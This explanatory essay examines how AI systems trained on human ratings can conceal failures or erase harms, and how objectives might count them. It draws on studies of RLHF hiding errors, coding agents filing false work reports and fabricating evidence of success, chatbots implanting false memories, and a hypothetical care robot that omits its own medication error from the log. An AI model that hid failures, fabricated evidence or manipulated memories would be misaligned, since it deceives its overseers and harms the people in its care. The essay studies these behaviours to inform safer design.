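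A more suspicious rater would prevent this, because with these values hiding errors is rewarded only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below five in six. But suspicion can also distort the assistant's behavior. Suppose that CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing and the rater is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. The best choice is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1, but the rater would value that at −4.4 because it looks just like a hidden failure. Attempting the installation with full logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects for overjustification, in which the assistant shows that it has nothing to hide by attempting an installation that will probably fail.

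Telling the learning program what the rater can't see helps in some cases. Lang and colleagues tested this correction on four versions of their examples. The corrected program found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the 50% version above, it still learned to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages, so the program could not learn from the rater's choices how much the person valued each.

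### From unseen events to forgotten ones

Lang and colleagues assume a rater whose state never changes, and they do not discuss forgetting, so extending their result to memory is an inference, though a fairly short one. Suppose the burns patient gives a rating in the evening, based only on what they remember. We can model the patient as observing nothing until the evening, and then only their own memories. A forgotten dressing change is then hidden from the rater just as a suppressed error message is. The theorem does not depend on why the rater lacks information, so it should still apply, provided the drug changes what the patient knows and not what they value.

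On the burns ward, the analgesic led to 35 units of distress, all remembered, while the amnestic led to 80 that the patient forgot and 5 that they remembered. So far, the patient has rated only the distress they remember, but a thoughtful patient who has forgotten the procedure might wonder whether it hurt. If they think there is a probability *h* that they were in pain, and otherwise assume that they slept through it, they will estimate their distress at 80*h* + 5. This is below 35 whenever *h* is below 0.375, in which case a robot trained on such ratings would learn to give the amnestic.

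Overjustification can also arise from gaps in memory. Suppose that a general anaesthetic would prevent all the pain, with the same 5 units of side effects. A patient who was 90% sure that any gap in memory concealed agony would estimate their distress at 77 units. The robot would earn a better rating by keeping the patient awake with the analgesic, because the patient would then know what had happened, even though this would cause 30 more units of real distress than the anaesthetic.

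Each robot only has to try different drugs and repeat whatever leads to better ratings, which doesn't require understanding memory. The same training could teach a robot to keep quiet about the antibiotic error, since admitting the error led to a worse rating.

Concealed losses and unfelt violations are slightly different, because the patient's ratings are the same whether or not they happen. Training on those ratings gives a robot no reason to steal from the coin collection or examine an unconscious patient without consent, but also no reason to refrain if either act would help it achieve something else.

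Lang and colleagues mention a more direct form of concealment that their model leaves out. An AI that manages a client's savings might falsely assure the client that the investments are growing. This supplies false evidence instead of withholding evidence, as the suppressed error message does. Giving false assurances may be easier for a system that communicates in words, and it would work even on a client who would have become suspicious if told nothing.

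### When a helpful assistant shows people less

A system that restricts what people see may still have a good objective. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that has exactly the same objective as the person it helps but has to learn that person's preferences. Each may see things the other can't.

Such an assistant often reveals errors. In one example, it installs CUDA on a computer that keeps no log, and the installation has a 50% chance of working. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant first switches on logging, the person runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore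 switches on logging, even though the log may show that the installation failed.

But this is not always the best policy. Emmons and colleagues define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and give the person strictly more information. They find three reasons why an assistant with the right goals might take such an action.

One reason for an assistant to interfere with what a person sees is to pass on something that only the assistant knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of the ten versions of CUDA, some of which won't work with the other software on the computer. The assistant knows which ones but can't say so, and can only remove items from the list. Its best option is to remove the incompatible versions so that the person chooses one that works. If the assistant can send messages freely, it no longer needs to interfere for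 this reason. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is then always a best solution in which the assistant doesn't interfere. They warn that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

Another reason for an assistant to mislead a person is to find out what they want. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers for a job, and both are designed for ordinary processors. Knowing whether this person generally prefers machines with graphics chips would help the assistant make similar choices for them later, so it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and observes which one they pick. Letting the assistant send messages to the person does not remove this incentive, because the missing information is in the person's head. The incentive disappears if the person can also tell the assistant what they prefer.

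The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. In one example, a person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual explains which is better and by how much, while a summary explains only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose more reliably when they see a larger difference between the options, as in the RLHF formula. With *β* = 1, readers of the summary expect a difference of 4 and choose correctly 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. Readers of the manual choose correctly slightly more often when the difference is 7, but only 73% of the time when it is 1, for an average of 3.86. The summary is slightly better, even though neither the person nor the assistant has private information to share.

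Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper choosing among five products while an assistant hid some of them. When the assistant knew nothing that the shopper didn't, hiding products only made the choice worse. When the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which effectively made the choice for the shopper. This result supports hiding things from people who choose badly, but it could easily be misused to justify hiding things from everyone.

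The filtered list looks less like concealment if the person knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, because they then learn more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, assuming that the person knows the assistant's policy. They prove that there is always a best pair of policies, for the person and the assistant, in which the assistant's policy does not interfere in this sense. The pair may require the person to follow a convention that few people would think of, such as choosing the first of two similar computers to signal a preference for graphics chips.

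Lang and colleagues similarly conclude that if RLHF raters knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, they would judge it correctly on average, and training would stop favouring policies that hid failures. This suggests that the two kinds of concealment can be told apart by how a person would respond to learning the policy. A patient can go on relying on a care robot after learning that it replaces a forty-page leaflet with the three side effects that matter. But if the patient learns that the robot never mentions its own medication errors, they will stop taking its silence as a sign that nothing went wrong, and the silence will no longer improve the rating.

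Emmons and colleagues model a person who remembers every observation, so their results don't cover amnestics. The results also don't show that an assistant that shared a patient's goals would ever want the patient to forget.

### False reports from coding agents

Experiments in 2024 produced this problem in language models. Emmons and colleagues cite two, by Wen and others and by Williams and others, in which optimising for human feedback taught the models to mislead people. More recent evidence comes mostly from coding agents, AI systems that write and test software for hours with little supervision. Like the rater in the installation example, the developer often sees only the agent's report of its work.

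*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents with records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after developers challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

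In one case, a developer asked an agent to fix a database that was missing some tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the program and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. On average, cases like this took about four more messages from the developer and nearly 13 minutes of recorded work by the agent to sort out.

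Yang and colleagues measured whether claims were accurate, not whether the agents were hiding anything, so the database agent may simply have failed to check its work. Many agents seem unaware of their errors. *FeatureArc* (2026), a test in which agents build software in stages, found that agents left earlier errors unnoticed in 95% of the stages that followed a failure. When an agent's last test in a stage did fail, the agent usually said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it, usually without checking.

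*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested agents on long programming tasks and examined their report at the end of each step. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no failed check or missing requirement. It did the same in 73% of successful steps, so such a report was only about 1.4 times as likely after a success as after a failure. Two of Anthropic's Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

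*Failure as a Process* (2026), which traced how coding agents fail, provides stronger evidence of concealment. In 26% of the failed attempts, the agent claimed success and gave fake evidence for it. Agents typically began fabricating evidence when they could no longer recover from a mistake, which is also when hiding an error is rewarded in the installation example. Ignorance of the failure is unlikely to explain the fake evidence, but the study does not show that training on ratings caused the fabrication.

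Not every test finds this behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and software small programming jobs in which a shortcut would look like a finished job. In 12 attempts, most combinations never took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and the two named exceptions, Codex and Gemini CLI, did so twice. These jobs were short, however, whereas the fabrications in *Failure as a Process* came after an agent had run out of ways to succeed. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that recent leading models have an "increased propensity to cheat, lie, and scheme". The coding studies are better evidence of cheating than of lying or scheming, since most of them cannot distinguish a lie from an unchecked belief.

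Yang and colleagues describe two clearer examples of the mechanism. One system learned to predict the output of software tools, and a language model scored its predictions. It began adding assurances of success to the predicted outputs, which raised its scores but not its accuracy. The other system, an assistant, began ending its answers with claims that they were helpful or perfect, until its developers added a rule against judging its own performance. Such tricks work only if the judge can be fooled by them. In another test that Yang and colleagues cite, fixed persuasive answers with no relevant content won less than 1% of comparisons.

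In most of these cases, the agent gave its developers a wrong impression, but its records still contained the evidence needed to correct it. Yang and colleagues built a detector from a leading language model to compare reports with those records. It found 87% of the claims that the researchers had marked as false or unsupported.

### Conversations and pictures that change memories

An AI can also affect what people remember without drugs. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a misleading question can alter a witness's memory. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether chatbots could alter memories more effectively.

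Researchers showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. A control group then went straight to a memory test. The other participants first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, either on a survey form, with a chatbot that followed a fixed script, or with a chatbot based on a language model. One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The researchers had instructed the language model to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them. When someone wrongly confirmed the detail about the car, it praised their attention and suggested that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle.

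| Who asked the misleading questions | False memories straight afterwards | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five misleading items, so people who talked to the language model wrongly remembered 1.8 of the five on average. At first, this was more than three times as many as in the control group. After a week it was less than twice as many, mainly because the control group's memories had become less accurate. But those who had talked to the language model were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

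The chatbot reinforced false memories because the researchers told it to agree with people, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary chatbot would do the same. But training on people's approval tends to make chatbots flatter their users. A chatbot that had learned to agree with users to get better ratings could reinforce false memories without being told to agree.

Pictures have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people looked at 24 photographs, played Pac-Man for two minutes and then saw a second set of images. For some groups, the researchers had used AI to change 12 of the photographs, for example by adding a military vehicle or altering a woman's expression. They then asked what had been in the originals. People who had seen the originals again averaged 2.3 false memories out of a possible 12. Those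 who had seen the edited photographs averaged 3.8, and those who had seen short AI-generated videos made from the edited photographs averaged 4.6. People formed these false memories even though every second set carried a label describing the images as enhanced.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, compared chatbots with written summaries in a study of 180 people. The participants read an article, and some then received subtle misinformation about it. Misleading summaries caused some false memories, but misleading conversations caused significantly more. According to PsyPost, the misinformation also made people less confident about things they remembered correctly. The participants were tested straight afterwards, and the article had no personal importance for them.

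These experiments distorted memories but did not erase them. They came closest to erasure when researchers removed things such as military uniforms from photographs, so that people might later deny having seen them. The experiments also dealt with details of strangers' lives. It may be harder to change someone's memory of an hour of their own pain, and none of the experiments tried to. None of them trained a system to alter memories to get a better score, either.

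Still, if the care robot remarked at lunchtime that the dressings had come off easily, it might change both what the patient remembers and the answer they give in the evening. The remark would need no prescription, and it would look like ordinary kindness to anyone reading the transcript.

### Records that an AI keeps

People who doubt their own memories can check a photograph, a message or a hospital log. AI systems increasingly produce or keep those records. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that some phone cameras automatically remove bystanders from pictures and do not keep the originals. If such a picture later matters to a criminal case, a witness who consults it may come to remember the street as empty.

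Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that such records give their keeper power. Two people who disagree about a past conversation have both forgotten parts of it, but the company behind an AI service may have a transcript of every exchange with a user. In one example, a customer challenges a refused loan, and the lender cites archived conversations that the customer has no comparable record of. Dorri and Zwick worry mainly about systems that remember too much, because people rely on others' forgetting to forgive and to change. But their point about selection also applies to concealment, since a company could mislead the customer by quoting some messages accurately and leaving out others.

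Their paper is purely theoretical, but research on AI agents shows how errors in records can spread. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added four tasks to a list of six, reported that there were now 14, and saved the wrong total in a file that tracked the state of the project. The developer happened to notice. Otherwise, another agent resuming the work later could have relied on the file, since it would have had no memory of the original session.

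AI systems vary in how easily a false record misleads them. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) tested several language models by putting false information into their stored memory and then giving them multiple-choice questions. The false memories changed 82 of 1,064 answers. One small model, Phi3-14b, changed about a third of its cybersecurity answers, while GPT-5.4-Mini changed almost none on any subject.

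On the burns ward, developers might respond to forgotten pain by ignoring the patient's ratings and counting the errors in the ward's log, which an amnestic cannot affect. But if the robot writes the log, this event-based objective counts only the errors that the robot records. Suppose the robot loses 50 points for each recorded medication error. It can avoid that loss by leaving out the antibiotic error, and the doctor who reviews the log then sees what they would have seen if the error had never happened, like the rater who saw no mention of CUDA. The patient might still remember the label on the antibiotic, but if they ask about it, the robot can truthfully reply that the log contains no record of a mistake.

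## Ways to write an objective that counts erased harms

A robot that writes its own log can lower an event-based harm total by leaving events out, and a robot that learns from evening ratings can lower its harm score by giving the patient an amnestic. More reliable data would help in both cases, but the designers would still have to decide what counts as harm. They could define harm formally, give weight to losses that nobody feels, predict what the patient would accept after hearing everything, or forbid certain acts outright. Whichever they choose, the objective should count forgotten pain, erased memories, concealed losses and violations the patient never felt. It should not stop a doctor from sedating a patient who consents, or a family from planning a surprise party.

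### Measuring harm against a default

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned the comparative account of harm into a formula that a machine can use. The paper begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so a system that considers only survival would score the treatments equally. Doctors prefer Treatment 1 because some of the patients who die from Treatment 2 would have lived without it.

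To capture this difference, Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. If a person in circumstances *x* has outcome *y* after action *a*, the harm is

*h* = Σ *P*(*y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*))

where *ā* is the default action, *y*′ is an outcome it might have had, and *P* is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened. *U* is the person's utility, a number for how good each result is by their own preferences. The "max" leaves out every case in which the default would have been no better, so a benefit to one patient cannot cancel a harm to another.

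If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% of patients it kills would have recovered untreated. Its expected benefit is also larger, 0.4 against 0.3, so a system that compares only averages rates the two treatments equally. Richens and colleagues therefore suggest maximising *U* − *λh*, where *U* is utility, *h* is harm and *λ* is the system's aversion to harm. With *λ* = 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

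In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for the person than the default level.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse. A default level helps separate harms from favours left undone. In one of their examples, Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but decides against it. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so Batman has not harmed him. But if Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would include them. A burns patient can likewise expect pain relief in hospital, so withholding an analgesic is a harm.

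The causal condition deals with another weakness of simple comparisons. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack is not a harm under a simple comparison, because he would have died anyway, but it is under the causal definition. Similarly, an overdose given by a care robot would still count as a harm even if another machine had been about to give the same one.

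Beckers and colleagues also object to the formula's use of default actions. If a doctor follows the usual guidelines and the patient has a severe, very rare allergic reaction, the doctor has performed the default action, so the formula gives a harm of zero even though the drug plainly harmed the patient.

In the ward example too, the choice of default can determine whether the amnestic counts as harmful. Using the earlier figures for felt distress, its harm is 0 compared with giving no drug, but 50 compared with giving the analgesic. A hospital could improve its robot's record just by choosing an undemanding default.

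Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different objection, which is that minimising harm can rank three treatments in a circle. They imagine tuberculosis patients whose outcomes run from 1, death, to 6, a cure without side effects:

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | One sixth at 1, five sixths at 4 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Half at 2, half at 5 | 3.5 |
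| Weak antibiotics | Five sixths at 3, one sixth at 6 | 3.5 |

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who compared two treatments at a time, and switched whenever the new one was at least as likely to help as to harm, could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse than no treatment for most patients. Sawant and Stensrud would compare average utilities instead, which cannot rank treatments in a circle like this.

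Their example depends on counting how many patients do worse and ignoring by how much, whereas Richens and colleagues' formula includes the amount. A system that maximised *U* − *λh*, with *λ* at zero or above, would leave its default only for a treatment with higher average utility, so its choices could not form a cycle. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate, the proportion of people who do worse, and a harm value, the size of the expected loss, but concentrates on the rate. For forgotten pain, the value is more useful, because a rate counts an hour of agony the same as a mild headache.

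All of these definitions depend on a utility or an outcome that someone else must supply. Richens and colleagues take the person's utility function as given. Beckers and colleagues accept that anyone who alleges harm must justify the choice of both the utility function and the default. So the formulas alone don't determine whether a concealed loss is a harm. If *U* counts only felt distress, the collector's utility is 0 whether the coin is stolen or safe, and the harm is 0. If the designers count the loss itself as 50, the theft lowers *U* from 0 to −50, and the harm is 50. The same applies to the patient whom a clinician examines without consent.

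Counting the loss does not make the robot's silence a harm. The news would cause the collector 30 units of distress, so the utility is −80 if the robot tells them and −50 if it stays silent. If telling is the default, silence causes 0 harm and 30 units of benefit. The utility function would also have to place some value on knowing about the theft to account for the concealment.

### Judging the pain and the erasure together

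Richens and colleagues developed their formula mainly for single actions, although they say it can be extended to sequences. This matters for erasure. Suppose the robot changes dressings unnecessarily and without pain relief, then erases the patient's memory of it that evening. As before, the procedure causes 80 units of distress, remembering it causes another 40, and the drug's side effects cause 5.

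| What the designers judge | Default | Felt distress | Felt distress under the default | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dressing change and the erasure together | Leave the dressings alone | 85 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| The erasure alone | Leave the memory alone | 85 | 120 | 0 | 35 |

The robot's conduct does 85 units of harm when assessed as a single plan. Taken by itself, though, the erasure counts as a benefit, because the 80 units of harm from the dressing change are already in the past. Designers who assessed each action separately would have to make sure that the dressing change still counted against the robot after the erasure.

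Judging the whole plan is harder when two machines share the work. If a day robot changes the dressings and a night robot looks after distressed patients, the night robot earns 35 units of credit for each memory it removes, so it would look most helpful on the wards where the day robot caused the most pain. The hospital could avoid this by scoring both robots on the patient's whole stay and fixing the default before either robot acts.

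### Inferring harm from what an AI does

Regulators would find it difficult to avoid these choices by inferring from a system's behaviour how much harm it is prepared to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who sees an AI's decisions and their results, and wants to know how much harm the AI itself expects a decision to do. The paper shows that the observer can only narrow the answer to a range, even assuming that the AI pursues the best expected result and has learned the true effects of its decisions in the setting where it is observed.

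For example, an observer may know that 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover with treatment. The share of all patients who die from the treatment but would have lived without it could then be anything from 0 to 20%. That share is 0 for Treatment 1 and 10% for Treatment 2, so both are consistent with what the observer knows.

Bellot and colleagues also assume that the observer can measure the result the AI is pursuing. If the AI has learned to pursue something else, the observer needs to know how closely that is related to the measured result. If the observer knows nothing about the relationship, past behaviour gives no basis for predicting what the AI will do in new conditions. As long as the ward stocked no amnestics, a robot that had learned to lower evening ratings might look just like one that had learned to lower distress.

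### Giving weight to events and goods

To make unfelt losses count, designers can add the weighted total of events, *E*, to felt distress, *F*, and include knowledge and bodily integrity among the things that events can damage:

*H* = *F* + *E*

Suppose they assign 50 units to a theft, 40 to leaving a patient ignorant of something important to them, and 100 to touching a patient without consent. The table shows how each total changes compared with leaving the patient, the memory or the coin alone.

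| Case | Change in *F* | Change in *H* |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten pain: a needless dressing change and an amnestic, never explained | 85 | 125 |
| Erased memory: removal of a painful memory, never explained | −35 | 5 |
| Concealed loss: a stolen coin that nobody mentions | 0 | 90 |
| Unfelt violation: an examination without consent, never disclosed | 0 | 140 |

All four cases now count as harms, but the erased memory only just does. If remembering would have caused 100 units of distress instead of 40, erasing the memory would change *H* by −55, and the robot would erase it, so patients with the most distressing memories would have the least protection. The designers could raise the weight on ignorance to 1,000, but the robot would then tell patients every upsetting detail that might matter to them, however frightened they were.

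No single weight will suit everyone, and the philosophical objections to objective lists apply here too. But a hospital, unlike a philosopher writing a general theory, could ask each patient on admission how much they want to hear about mistakes, bad news and procedures they may forget. For patients with no opinion, it could use the average of earlier patients' answers. Asking patients also fits Richens and colleagues' formula, in which *U* already stands for the person's own preferences.

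Asking patients also answers much of the worry about paternalism. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's utility function but allow exceptions. They might, for instance, use a parent's idea of what is good for a child to judge whether refusing the child ice cream is a harm. That is reasonable for a four-year-old, but a robot should not treat an adult patient this way. If a competent adult has asked not to hear bad news that nobody can act on, the objective should give that knowledge zero weight. Leaving knowledge out of the objective altogether is no less paternalistic, because it puts comfort above the truth for every patient.

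In practice, *E* includes only the events that reach it. If the ward detects one secret examination in ten, the expected penalty falls from 140 to 14. The patient cannot report a violation they did not feel, so the evidence has to come from records that the robot does not control, such as the pharmacy's stock of drugs or a camera that someone else reviews.

The weights add no penalty for ignorance in consented sedation as long as they apply only to what the patient has not agreed to. A patient who knows that midazolam will prevent memories is not ignorant in the relevant sense, so only the pain and side effects count. The surprise party needs another adjustment, because the guest of honour is unaware of something important for a week. The designers could count ignorance only if it lasts beyond a fixed date for telling the person. This would exempt the party, which the guest will learn about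 on Saturday, but not the robot's silence, because the robot has no date for mentioning the antibiotic.

### Asking what the person would accept

A robot could use a full-disclosure test instead of adding up weights. It would predict whether the patient would accept an act after hearing everything about it, including what the act would hide and what the alternatives were. This test does not require a theory of welfare. A patient who cares only about experience may be content for the robot to say nothing about the coin, while another may want to know whatever the consequences.

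The same patient may give different answers at different times. Suppose the robot is deciding whether to give the amnestic when an analgesic is available. Before the procedure, a patient who understood the choice would almost certainly refuse the amnestic, because it would mean 50 more units of distress. In the evening, a patient who knew nothing about it would have no complaint. If somebody then explained what had happened, the patient might be angry, or might not mind because the pain was over. In the experiment by Shardlow and colleagues, people were also much more willing to favour the longer, forgotten pain once the treatment was over.

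The later self is also a poor judge if the act has changed what the person values. Elisabeth, who took propranolol and stopped resenting the people who had bullied her, may now see no need for an apology. If somebody had slipped her the drug, her later approval would mean little. But she chose to take it while she still resented them, and that choice is much better evidence that she accepted the change.

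The informed earlier self should therefore decide. This is the person as they were just before the act, with the values they had then and the information they would have gained later, including how they would feel afterwards. The test applies afresh to each act, so it need not bind people to old preferences, a problem Carroll and colleagues warned about in systems that rely on a person's initial state. If a patient's values change during a month in hospital, the new values govern the next decision, unless the robot caused the change in a way the patient would have refused.

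Patients' later reactions are still useful for checking the robot's predictions. The ward could tell a sample of patients what happened and record how many objected. Someone other than the robot should write the explanation, because a robot could get almost anyone to accept an amnestic by calling it "something to make tomorrow easier." Without such checks, a robot rewarded for predicted acceptance would have the same incentive to mislead as one rewarded for good ratings.

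Predicting that someone would consent is also no substitute for asking them when that is possible. Many patients would agree to let a medical student examine them under anaesthetic, but a student who relies on that guess still wrongs them by not asking. The robot should use a prediction only if it cannot ask, as may be the case when a patient panics without warning, or if asking would spoil something the person wants, such as the surprise party. Most guests of honour, if told everything in advance, would approve of both the party and the secrecy. The few who hate surprises would refuse, so their friends probably shouldn't throw them one.

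With those limits, the test handles the four cases fairly well. It rejects needless pain followed by an amnestic, but allows sedation the patient has chosen. It allows removing a memory only if the patient would want it gone. It treats theft and secret examinations as unacceptable to nearly everyone, and it lets people decide for themselves whether to hear bad news.

The test does not work for infants or people with advanced dementia, who may have no view about what they should know. For them, the robot would have to rely on felt distress and some basic protections for the body. The test also leaves out other people, such as the next patient of a doctor whose victims have all chosen to forget.

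### Rules that apply whatever the total

Predictions can be wrong, and enough distress can outweigh anything given a finite weight. Developers may therefore want to forbid some acts regardless of the total. The robot would first discard every option that broke a rule, then choose the least harmful of the rest.

AI companies already have rules of this kind. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude basically never to lie to people or actively deceive them, including with white lies or true statements chosen to give a false impression. Anthropic also tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone, Anthropic regards that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. This resembles the full-disclosure test,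 except that it depends on the influencer's reaction instead of the other person's.

These rules would forbid the robot's reply that the log contains no record of a mistake, since that is true only because the robot left the mistake out. They would not clearly forbid the robot from keeping quiet if nobody asked.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains a broader commitment. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". Erasing a patient's memory without consent would seem to undermine autonomy even if the robot never said anything false. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and models' capabilities and limits.

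OpenAI's Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override a rule at the highest level, called "root", but developers and users can override many of the others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) keeps this distinction between hard rules and defaults. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version put "Do not lie" at the user level, making it a default. An adjustable rule suits a patient who asks for a comforting story, but it could also let a hospital make its robot hide errors.

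Other parts of the October 2025 document are relevant to the antibiotic. OpenAI lists incorrect medication dosages among the mistakes an assistant might make, and says that giving users the information they need to make their own decisions can reduce the impact. It also commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages outside developers to do the same but does not require it, so a company that built a care robot on an OpenAI model could choose not to.

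When two root-level principles conflict, OpenAI wants the model to default to inaction. This is a sensible precaution for a chatbot that might otherwise help somebody build a weapon. On a hospital ward, however, inaction can mean leaving a patient in pain or saying nothing about a mistake. A rule for care robots would have to count silence about a known error as an action.

Written rules also work only if the model follows them, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its released models do not yet fully reflect it.

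### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union has made one such rule into law. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are met. The technique must materially distort a person's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. And that decision must cause "significant harm" to them or somebody else, or be reasonably likely to.

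The European Commission issued guidelines on the ban in February 2025. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists the harms they cover as physical, psychological, financial and economic. Nothing in that list requires the victim to remember the harm or find out about it. A person who loses savings through a deceptive system is poorer whether or not they notice, and an injured person is still injured after taking a drug that erases the memory. Under the guidelines, the influence itself can also go unnoticed. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes their example of images that flash past too quickly for people to consciously register.

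Forgotten pain that does no bodily damage is less certain to count. It is physical and psychological while it lasts, so it seems to belong on the list. But a court that judged significance by lasting effects might decide that an hour of pain with no consequences was not significant enough. The guidelines would not settle the matter, because they are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

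For most of the standard cases, the requirement of a distorted decision is a bigger obstacle than the meaning of "significant harm". A robot that injects an amnestic without asking, a clinician who examines an unconscious patient, and a thief who takes a coin from a vault don't lead the person affected to decide anything. The examples in *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, concern systems that influence what people do, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm.

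The ban fits the antibiotic error better. Suppose the patient asks about the label, and the robot's answer about the log persuades them not to call a doctor. The robot's deception has changed the patient's decision, and another wrong dose could cause serious injury. The ban would apply even if the patient never learned why they had become ill.

The ban is also unlikely to be too broad. A surprise party distorts the guest's plans but does no significant harm. The legislators add in the Act's preamble that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent, so it should not prevent ordinary sedation.

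An assistant that follows company rules against lying can still help with the catering for a surprise party and decline to discuss the plans with the guest of honour. But rules about deception do not cover a violation the patient never feels, because it can happen without anyone saying anything to the patient. A care robot would need a separate rule against touching patients or altering their memories without consent, much as the US guidance on examinations under anaesthetic requires written consent instead of relying on doctors to be honest afterwards.
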